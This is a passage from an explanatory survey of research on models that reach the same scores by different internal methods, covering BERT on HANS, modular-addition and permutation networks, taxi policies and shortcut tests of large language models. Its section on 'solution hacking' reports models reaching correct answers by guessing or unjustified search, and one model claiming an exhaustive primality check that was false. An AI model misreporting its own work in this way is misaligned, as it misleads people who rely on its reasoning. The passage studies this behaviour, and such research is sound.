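Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller cluster treats a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger one is sensitive to grammatical units. This is supported by the smaller cluster's tendency to do better on the non-entailed constituent pairs. A model that ignores structure can't detect that a hypothesis is a complete unit of the premise, so it can't learn the constituent rule. But a model that strictly followed the overlap rule would also fail on those pairs, so the two descriptions can only be tendencies.

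The clusters also differ on MNLI itself. The gap is only half a percentage point, but that is two and a half standard deviations, so the 12 models may simply be worse in general. Juneja and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Cluster membership separates the models somewhat better on HANS than on MNLI, and models that did better on the constituent pairs tended to do worse on MNLI, which a difference in general quality would not explain. They still warn against dismissing the link with MNLI accuracy, because a model's position relative to the clusters seems to follow its MNLI accuracy more linearly than its HANS accuracy. This link is less certain because they measured MNLI accuracy and the convexity gaps on the same evaluation set.

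This result belongs to grade (a), where models score equally but answer some test items differently, although the scores here are only roughly equal. McCoy and colleagues had already found that two of these runs disagree on about 7% of MNLI pairs. The convexity gap links the disagreements to a division in the weights.

### What a barrier means

A barrier between two networks doesn't necessarily mean that they compute different things. The two versions of the tiny network with weights of 1 and 4 have a barrier between them but compute exactly the same thing. Reordering the units of a larger network can also create a barrier without changing what the network computes. Juneja and colleagues checked for this with a method that looks for the best matching between two models' units. The method left the units in their original order, so reordering probably doesn't explain the barriers, though the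 method could have missed a better match.

The clusters are also separate only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between them on which MNLI loss hardly changes, and the models along these paths did poorly on the HANS overlap pairs. So BERT's Rashomon set seems to contain many models that follow the shortcut, including some that ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

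Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 BERTs on QQP, a dataset for recognising duplicate questions, to find out whether runs in the worse cluster would leave it with more training. These models also formed two clusters. During training, models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The researchers conclude that a run can get stuck in a cluster, and that it might be possible to predict early in training which rule a model will follow.

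The evidence for trapping is weaker for the MNLI models, which McCoy and colleagues had already trained. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth pass through MNLI, more than three times as long as these runs lasted, so some of the 12 models might have improved with more training. On QQP, the clusters differ by only 1.2 points on a stress test with reordered words, so a trapped run loses little accuracy.

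On MNLI, the clear clusters disappeared when Juneja and colleagues used RoBERTa, which is pretrained for longer than BERT. They also disappeared when the team trained BERT's new output layer first and then the whole network. When only the output layer is trained, the loss has a single minimum, so every run begins the second stage from about the same place.

### Joining the layers of different BERTs

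To find where in the network two models differ, which a barrier does not show, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the first layers of one BERT to the remaining layers of another. From the same 100 models, they took the ten that did best on the HANS overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, which gave 190 pairs of models. They added no connecting layer and did no further training, so the second model's layers took the first model's internal values directly as input.

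Joining two models at an early layer hardly changed MNLI accuracy, whichever models were used. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, accuracy fell significantly if one model was from the best ten and the other from the worst ten, but hardly fell if both were from the same group. A statistical comparison of the models' internal values also showed that the two groups diverged in these late layers. The difference is therefore concentrated in about the last three of the smaller BERT's 12 layers.

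Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build similar, generally useful features first and rely on word overlap or syntax only in the last layers. This fits McCoy and colleagues' earlier suggestion that BERT has the grammatical information it needs but doesn't use it for inference. Some of the early similarity is expected because all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights. The experiment leaves out the 80 models in between, and it shows where the difference arises but not what the last layers compute. Like the clusters, it concerns models that already disagree on some MNLI pairs, so it is another case of grade (a).

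### Addition on a clock face

Arithmetic allows a stricter comparison. In modular addition, a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The networks in this research usually add numbers modulo 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all. Two networks that get every sum right give the same answer to every possible input, which nobody can establish for BERT. If they also compute the answer differently, they are an example of grade (c).

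Earlier work had described one procedure that such networks learn, the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second. Both procedures start by placing the numbers at equal distances around a circle and storing each one as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5).

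The Clock adds the two angles. For 9 + 5, it works like this:

1. Calculate the cosine of the combined angle by multiplying coordinates: cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5.
2. Calculate its sine in the same way: sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.
3. Compare the resulting point, (0.5, 0.87), with each possible answer. It lies at 60 degrees, exactly where 2 is, so 2 gets the highest score, 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.87.

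The Pizza never multiplies the coordinates of one input by those of the other. It takes the point halfway between them:

1. Average the two points: x = −0.43 and y = −0.25. This midpoint lies inside the circle, at 210 degrees.
2. Calculate |x| − |y| = 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18.
3. Calculate (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (0.68 − 0.18) / 1.41 = 0.35.
4. Compare the new point, (0.18, 0.35), with each possible answer. It lies at 63 degrees, closest to 2, which gets a score of 0.40. The numbers 3 and 1 get 0.35 and 0.34.

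This works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. For a sum of 2, the line runs from 30 to 210 degrees and contains the midpoints of the pairs (1, 1), (11, 3) and (9, 5). The areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. Steps 2 and 3 roughly double the midpoint's angle, and doubling either 30 or 210 degrees gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. Real networks use a more complicated version of these two steps.

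The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a 12-hour circle, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Their sums are 8 and 10, but the midpoint can't tell them apart. The formulas for the scores show the difference:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and w is the angle between successive numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza is 1 when the inputs are equal, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for opposite numbers.

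With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

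### Evidence for the two procedures

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Attention determines how much each input contributes at a given point in a transformer. In ordinary attention these amounts depend on the inputs, which lets the network multiply one input by another, while in constant attention they are fixed.

After isolating individual circles in the constant-attention network, they found that the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%. They also measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale where 1 means no dependence. The constant-attention network scored 0.17, as expected from the extra factor in the Pizza, and the ordinary network scored 0.85. Finally, they compared the effects of small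 changes to each input. These effects were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary one. The Clock should make them differ because it multiplies the inputs.

These networks fit grade (c) only if we compare their final answers alone. They give each answer different scores, much as two classifiers can give the same yes-or-no answers but different estimates of risk. Anyone who can see the scores can find evidence that the networks differ without examining their weights.

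### What decides which procedure a network learns

Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with a low share of ordinary attention learned the Pizza, and those with a high share learned the Clock, with a clear transition between them. The transition came at a higher share in wider networks.

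They attribute this to what each part of the network can compute easily. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can compute by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU is a common function that turns negative numbers into zero. Widening a network helps these layers more than it helps attention. Since the task was the same, this is another case in which architecture affects which of several successful solutions a network learns.

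Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, and many used neither in a recognisable form. Among the transformers that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

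### A dispute about permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations, form another group. Doing one permutation and then a second gives the same result as doing a single third one. A network can learn to predict the third from the first two, and there are only 14,400 pairs to check.

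Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used such tasks to test the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. They proposed an algorithm that works for any group with finitely many elements:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into matrices, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements.
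2. Multiply the two matrices.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the numbers on its diagonal. This total, the trace, is highest when c is the right answer, because the matrices then cancel out.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm becomes the Clock. To add 9 and 5, it rotates by 270 and 150 degrees. Rotating back by 60 degrees for the answer 2 leaves a full turn, which has a trace of 2. If it instead rotates back by 30 degrees for the answer 1, the remaining rotation is equivalent to 30 degrees and has a trace of 1.73.

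A group has several basic families of matrices that could serve in step 1. In the permutation network that the researchers examined most closely, two of these families accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores and for nearly all of the weights that represent inputs and outputs. Removing the parts of the computation that the algorithm requires destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did not hurt it and sometimes improved it.

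However, networks with different seeds differed in which families of matrices they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues therefore found support for weak universality, the claim that networks share general principles, but not for strong universality, the claim that they learn the same features and circuits. Because features and circuits can differ between networks, understanding one network is not enough to know how another works.

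Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and group in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Instead, almost every neuron sorted the permutations into a few classes, called cosets, and gave nearly the same value to all permutations in a class.

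One such neuron helps determine whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves that object to some intermediate place, and the second moves an object from some place to place 1. The combined permutation does what the neuron checks for only if these two places are the same. The neuron adds one value for each:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
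| Value if the first permutation moves the object here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value if the second permutation takes its object from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is −2 + 2 = 0 if both places are 2, and −2 − 2 = −4 if they are 2 and 4. A total of zero means yes, and any other total means no. But ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 such questions about which object moves where, and together the answers identify each of the 120 permutations.

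This account, unlike the matrix account, predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. If zero means yes, the change should prevent errors because negative totals would no longer become zero. When Stander and colleagues tried this in 128 trained networks, accuracy rose from 99.99% to 100%, and the average loss fell from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion. Reversing the sign of both values made no difference, as expected, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero.

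Stander and colleagues also explain why the earlier evidence seemed to support matrix multiplication. They prove that counting shared cosets can produce scores that correlate with the traces. Both accounts therefore fit much of the networks' output but describe different intermediate steps. The coset account is the better explanation because it predicts the effects of changing those steps. However, Stander and colleagues did not repeat all of the earlier experiments that removed parts of the network.

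The two papers describe the same kind of network, so their dispute is not an example of two networks working differently. The differences between seeds are a better example. Stander and colleagues also found circuits based on various kinds of coset. Two networks that combine all 14,400 pairs correctly but use different cosets belong to grade (c), if we count using different cosets as a different way of computing the answer.

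### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

In 2025, two papers argued that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both with the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, leaving 3 when divided by 7 rules out most numbers below 91, as does leaving 10 when divided by 13, and only the number 10 meets both conditions.

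McCracken and colleagues argue that the circles in these networks work like Stander and colleagues' cosets, but less exactly. The neurons for one circle respond when the answer is in a set of numbers close together on that circle. Another circle has the numbers in a different order, so the answer belongs to a different set, and after several circles only one number fits well. The theory predicts that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this was true of Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. Because the sets resemble cosets, McCracken and colleagues suggest that the same description may cover permutations, though they did not test other groups.

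This shows that the procedures share a general strategy, but they may still carry it out differently. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that use the same search method with different data structures. The two programs for the overlap rule in the first section likewise follow one rule but take different steps, and grade (c) is about the steps.

The second paper makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the networks also share their internal representations. In the first layer after attention, the input to a typical neuron is approximately:

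cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

Here n is the modulus, f determines which circle the neuron uses, and φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts that the network learns. If the two shifts are equal for every neuron on a circle, those neurons depend only on the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. The possible inputs then fill a disc, rather than lying on a circle as they would in a Clock.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found nearly the same disc in the supposed Clock as in the Pizza. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the group of neurons they plotted. They then trained 703 networks with each type of attention and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If a neuron's two shifts are equal, this maximum falls where the two inputs are equal, and most neurons had it there or nearby. On a standard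 measure of the distance between two distributions, the two types of network were 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from networks that receive the two inputs side by side, whose shifts were mostly unequal.

This is good evidence that ordinary attention doesn't produce a pure Clock, but weaker evidence that the two types of network use the same algorithm, because other results in the paper show differences. On Zhong and colleagues' measure of how similarly the two inputs affect the output, the types were 0.77 apart, although individual networks overlapped. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a term that depends directly on a + b, as the Clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take this as a sign that attention does a weak form of multiplication. On the same similarity measure, both types were far from networks that simply add the two points, so neither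 is a plain Pizza.

The results fit a continuous scale better than two separate algorithms. Networks with ordinary attention do some multiplication in addition to the Pizza algorithm, and those with constant attention do little or none. Zhong and colleagues had already suspected that hybrids exist. If we count different amounts of multiplication as different steps, the networks still belong to grade (c), but they differ less than the names Clock and Pizza suggest. Visible differences inside a network can also be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits with different connections in language models can carry out the same computation.

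### Taxis that drive identically

Researchers can also look for identical behaviour in networks that make a series of decisions. Gross and colleagues trained networks to drive a simulated taxi by imitating a driver that was optimal for a shift of five jobs. The taxi had to pick up passengers and take them to their destinations before it ran out of fuel. Each network received ten facts about the situation, such as the taxi's position, its fuel and the number of completed jobs, and chose one of six actions.

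The verification program showed that 82 of 100 networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs, wherever passengers appeared. The other 18 fell into nine groups, all of which failed at least sometimes.

To compare the 82 networks internally, Gross and colleagues ranked the ten inputs by how strongly small changes in them affect the output. Many rankings differed, but often not by much. In the paper's examples, the signal that the shift is over always ranks first, fuel and the taxi's two coordinates rank second to fourth in varying order, and whether a passenger is on board always ranks fifth. The rankings are based on attribution scores, and differences in these don't show that the networks compute their decisions differently. The scores are also averages over all the situations in the training data, including ones that these taxis never reach. The networks may choose different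 actions in those situations, which could explain some of the differences in ranking.

Gross and colleagues then tested five of the identical networks on longer shifts. The table shows the probability that each completed every job. "Majority vote" means the taxi takes the action that most of the five networks choose.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
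| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These differences put the networks in grade (b) rather than grade (c). The number of completed jobs is one of the inputs, so a longer shift gives the networks input values they never had to act on before. Even a complete check of the five-job task could not show which networks would perform well on a longer shift.

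The taxi can do better than the vote by choosing among all the actions that at least one of the five networks picks. With the right choices, it can complete all the jobs, even in a shift of ten. Finding those choices requires the verification program again, but it examines only 6,209 situations instead of 72,064.

Gross and colleagues attribute the networks' different results on longer shifts to their internal differences. The five networks must differ in some way that affects those results, but the rankings may not capture it. This could be tested by comparing pairs of networks that have the same ranking with pairs that have different rankings. If both kinds of pair had different results on longer shifts equally often, the rankings would not help predict which networks fail together.

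## 2023 to 2026: shortcuts in large language models

Researchers checked every possible input to the networks that add numbers, but they cannot do this for a large language model. They have to judge its method from its answers and any reasoning it writes out. Unlike BERT, which needed fine-tuning on MNLI, these models can work from a prompt that contains an instruction or a few labelled pairs, with no change to their weights. Eight or sixteen pairs are too few to teach a model MNLI's regularities, so a prompted model that follows the overlap rule probably learned the rule in earlier training.

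### HANS with prompted models

In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) put 16 MNLI pairs into a prompt for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It scored 77.6% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS, while the larger version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 89.1% and 77.1%. Si and colleagues took GPT-3's smaller drop from MNLI to HANS (2.3 points, compared with 12.0 for RoBERTa) as evidence that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning.

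The raw gap is misleading, because guessing scores 33% on MNLI, which has three labels, and 50% on HANS, which has two. If we rescale both tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, GPT-3 falls from 66 on MNLI to 51 on HANS, and RoBERTa falls from 84 to 54. GPT-3 still loses less, but mainly because it started lower. PAWS, a test of duplicate questions on which high word overlap is no longer a reliable clue, gives better evidence for prompting. GPT-3 scored 73.7% on it and RoBERTa 39.5%.

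An overall HANS score also doesn't show whether a model errs more towards "entailment" or "non-entailment". Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models eight MNLI examples each, tested them on 300 entailed and 300 non-entailed HANS pairs, and reported the results by label. In the next table, "difference" is again how much more often a model answers "non-entailment" when that is right than when it is wrong. The last column gives the difference when the model was also prompted to analyse the grammar in words before answering.

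| Model | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right | Difference | Difference with written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% | 38 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 81% | 73 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 91% | 63 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97% | 70% | 67 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 39% | 21 | −83 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 61 | 55 |
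| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 58 | 54 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 39 | 46 |
| Llama 2 | 94% | 68% | 62 | 49 |
| CodeLlama | 89% | 69% | 58 | 47 |

Most of these models separated the two kinds of pair far better than the original BERT, whose difference was at most 14 points. But eight of the ten still made more mistakes on the non-entailed pairs than on the entailed ones, as the overlap rule predicts, and GPT-4 got 36% of the non-entailed pairs wrong. Size does not explain the ranking. PaLM and Flan-PaLM each have 540 billion weights but differ by 19 points, while Llama 2, with 70 billion, did slightly better than either.

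Written analysis reduced the difference for nine of the ten models. The drops for GPT-4 and PaLM are small enough to be due to chance, but text-davinci-001 began to answer "entailment" almost every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo got over 90% of both kinds wrong, probably because many of its answers weren't usable labels. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might work better. The models were also imitating a few handwritten analyses, so the result may not apply to later models trained to reason at length.

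A prompt can introduce a shortcut. *DecodingTrust* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 examples in which a HANS construction happened to predict the label. Examples with passive sentences misled both models, though GPT-4 was harder to mislead overall. Instructions can steer models away from a shortcut, but they work better for some models than others. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* tested models on inputs where the intended feature and a distracting one called for different answers. Averaged over several tasks, an instruction to use the intended feature raised the share of answers consistent with that feature by 12.2 points for text-davinci-002, but by only 1.6 points for the base model, davinci. A prompted model's HANS score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

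### Deleting the words a reader needs

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight more recent models by damaging the sentences and measuring how much the models' performance fell. Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3 have published weights, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 ran on a cloud service. The damage included removing every noun, shuffling the words and deleting the premise. People find many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label, so a model that still does well may be using something other than the intended inference.

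They ran the same tests on ANLI, a dataset built to contain fewer cues. Its annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. Since clean scores differ between datasets, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (perturbed − chance) / (clean − chance)

For example, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 72. This means RoBERTa kept 72% of its gain over guessing.

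Damaging the text can also bias a model towards one answer. When nouns were removed from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of the pairs the same label, and its raw accuracy implies an R of only 22. To correct for this bias, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each label's average score over all items from its score on each item, then choose the label that most exceeds its own average. With this correction, DeepSeek's R is 49.

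The table gives R for MNLI, then for ANLI. The figures for RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok use raw accuracy.

| Model | Without nouns | Words shuffled | Without the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 / 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 / 19 | 52 / 2 | 39 / 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 / 14 | 52 / 2 | 32 / 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 / 29 | 46 / 15 | 27 / 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 / 26 | 46 / 26 | 26 / 37 |
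| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 / 25 | 42 / 21 | 29 / 33 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 / 25 | 32 / 18 | 17 / 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 / 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 / 38 | – | – |

With nouns removed from the sentence pairs, every model that answers directly keeps 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models have the same training data, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of model size. The larger one scores 10 points higher on intact ANLI pairs, but without nouns both keep almost the same share of their above-chance performance on MNLI.

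In the last column, where the premise is removed, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer keep a larger share on ANLI than on MNLI, which is harder to explain if ANLI simply has fewer cues. This may be because much of ANLI draws on Wikipedia, so a model may already know whether a hypothesis is true. Deleting the nouns removes the names that such knowledge depends on.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, retains nearly the same share on both datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because this is one model tested on the first 400 items of each task. Its provider returns no label scores, so they could not correct for a preference for one answer. That correction more than doubled DeepSeek's R on MNLI, and a similar preference could be hiding a gap in Grok's results. They also cannot switch off Grok's reasoning to test whether it explains the similar shares.

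### Memorisation or shortcuts

MNLI has been public for years, so the models may have seen its pairs in training and recognised them despite the damage. OLMo's developers publish its training text, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for matching runs of 13 words. They found the premises of 21% of MNLI pairs, compared with 72% in the first round of ANLI. Familiar source text therefore can't explain why the damage lowers performance less on MNLI. They also compared items whose premises they had found with the remaining items. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, when chance alone would produce about four. The search could still have missed reworded copies.

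A stronger test needs sentences that no model has seen. The researchers took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two other language models wrote hypotheses in two styles. The first style followed MNLI's instructions and imitated its examples, while the second avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs for which every label matched the intended one. This left 168 pairs in the first style and 148 in the second. Another 52 pairs came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, for a total of 368.

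If memorisation explains the results on MNLI, the advantage should disappear on new pairs of either style. If shortcuts explain them, it should remain on the new MNLI-style pairs and shrink on the others. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of the advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%), which memorising MNLI's test items can't explain.

When only nouns and verbs remained, the pattern reversed, with 42–59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this to the loss of cue words such as "not" and "never". But a model that interprets both sentences correctly could produce the same reversal, because removing "not" can also remove the contradiction, as it does for "The bridge opened in May" and "The bridge did not open in May". Similarly, some contradictions remain visible without nouns, so R measures valid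 inference from the remaining words as well as shortcuts.

Deleting the premise avoids this problem because the model then has nothing to compare the hypothesis with. OLMo 3 32B's R of 39 on MNLI corresponds to about 55% accuracy, close to the 54.3% of the hypothesis-only classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained. This is good evidence that the model can use the old cues, but not that it needs them. A model can also do well without the evidence for reasons other than a shortcut. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages, most likely because they had already learned the answers in training.

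The eight models scored 93–98% on the intact cue-free pairs, while a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 41.9%, so the models must have used the premise. Word overlap could have helped, because the instructions for these pairs did not target it, but it can't explain the whole score. A model that used overlap to identify every entailed pair and guessed between "neutral" and "contradiction" for the rest would score only about 67%.

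The models can thus draw these inferences without the usual cues. But the pairs are easy, most were labeled by only one volunteer, and they were not designed to reverse roles as HANS does, so they don't show that the models would handle every HANS construction.

### Correct answers to science problems

Science problems provide more evidence of method, because models write out their solutions. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use "solution hacking" for a solution that reaches the correct answer but replaces the ability the problem was meant to test with a shortcut. They ask three questions about each solution:

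- Does the shortcut replace an essential step, and not just an incidental one?
- Does it bypass the ability being tested, or is it a legitimate alternative method?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that it fits some of the conditions?

Experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics and chemistry applied this standard to 300 solutions by three leading models. Each solution went to one expert, who didn't know whether an automatic check had flagged it. The experts judged 35.2% of the solutions to be hacks, but the sample was chosen to include many suspicious ones.

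Ren and colleagues used a panel of three language models to judge a larger set of 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, only about ten points better than calling every solution clean. It found 61.2% of the 103 hacks that the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, so about a third of the solutions it flagged were clean by the experts' standard.

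The judge flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Correct | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
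| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini when only unflagged solutions count. This order is uncertain because there are only about 320 solutions per model. Models on the panel don't vote on their own solutions, so a Gemini solution is flagged only if both remaining judges vote to flag it, while a GPT-5.5 solution needs two votes out of three. This makes Gemini's 8.2% hard to compare with the other figures.

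Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions. The enriched sample could have distorted that comparison, but their estimates also rose when they corrected for the sampling using an earlier version of the judge. But both checks combine correct and incorrect answers, so it is less certain that the shares among correct answers are too low.

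The judge flagged solutions to hard problems much more often. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). These percentages include solutions with wrong answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of subjects, and it excluded any question that leading models could already answer.

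### When a search is a wrong method

One of the paper's examples shows how much the definition depends on a problem's purpose. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It calculated the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a local search instead of the intended number-theoretic derivation and checked only that its candidate matched the product.

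But here a match is conclusive, because every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes. Suppose the task is to find two consecutive primes whose product is 10,403. The square root is just under 102, and the nearest primes on either side, 101 and 103, multiply to 10,403, so no other pair can be right. The same is true of six primes. Whether the model's search is a "wrong method" therefore depends on what the problem was meant to test. It is a good way to find the primes, but if the aim was to test a particular derivation, the problem should have required it.

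Other examples are flawed regardless of the aim. When asked to identify a thallium salt, a model proposed thallium sulfate from memory and checked that its thallium content, 81% by mass, fitted the data. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its reasoning did not rule them out. In another case, a model guessed a general formula involving the golden ratio from the first six terms of a sequence, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9.

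Disputes over whether a search is legitimate probably affect only a minority of the flagged solutions. Numerical search and enumeration account for about 16% of the hacks in mathematics and a smaller share in physics and chemistry, where models more often guessed a formula or an answer. These shares are rough because an earlier version of the judge often disagreed with the experts about the type of shortcut.

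Ren and colleagues accept that the definition depends on a problem's purpose, as Geirhos and colleagues did for shortcuts in general. An early version of the judge flagged 75.5% of answers to questions that test factual knowledge, although recall was what those questions required.

Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up, to test whether they could have derived the answers they guessed. The strictest instruction lowered accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. The share of solutions that were correct and not flagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so flagged solutions accounted for more than half of the lost accuracy. On olympiad-level mathematics, a milder instruction raised the correct, unflagged share from 51.9% to 56.2%. If that gain is not due to chance, the models had sometimes taken shortcuts on problems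 they could solve properly.

A written solution is still imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. In one case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and the automatic judge accepted the claim, but an expert found that the number equals 23² × 1,867. Errors in a written solution also may not have affected the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped the connections between steps in 1,260 pieces of model reasoning and found that reasoning models do not use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. It also found that the connections in the text did not match the measured causal influence of one step on another.

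### Easy questions and consistency

A model can also have an ability without using it every time. Suppose two models each answer ten questions, with every question worded in ten ways. The first model answers six questions correctly in every wording and always gets the other four wrong. The second answers each question correctly in six of its ten wordings. Both score 60%, but only the first is reliable on any question, while the second can answer all ten in some wordings. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) makes this distinction and measures it in more than twenty models.

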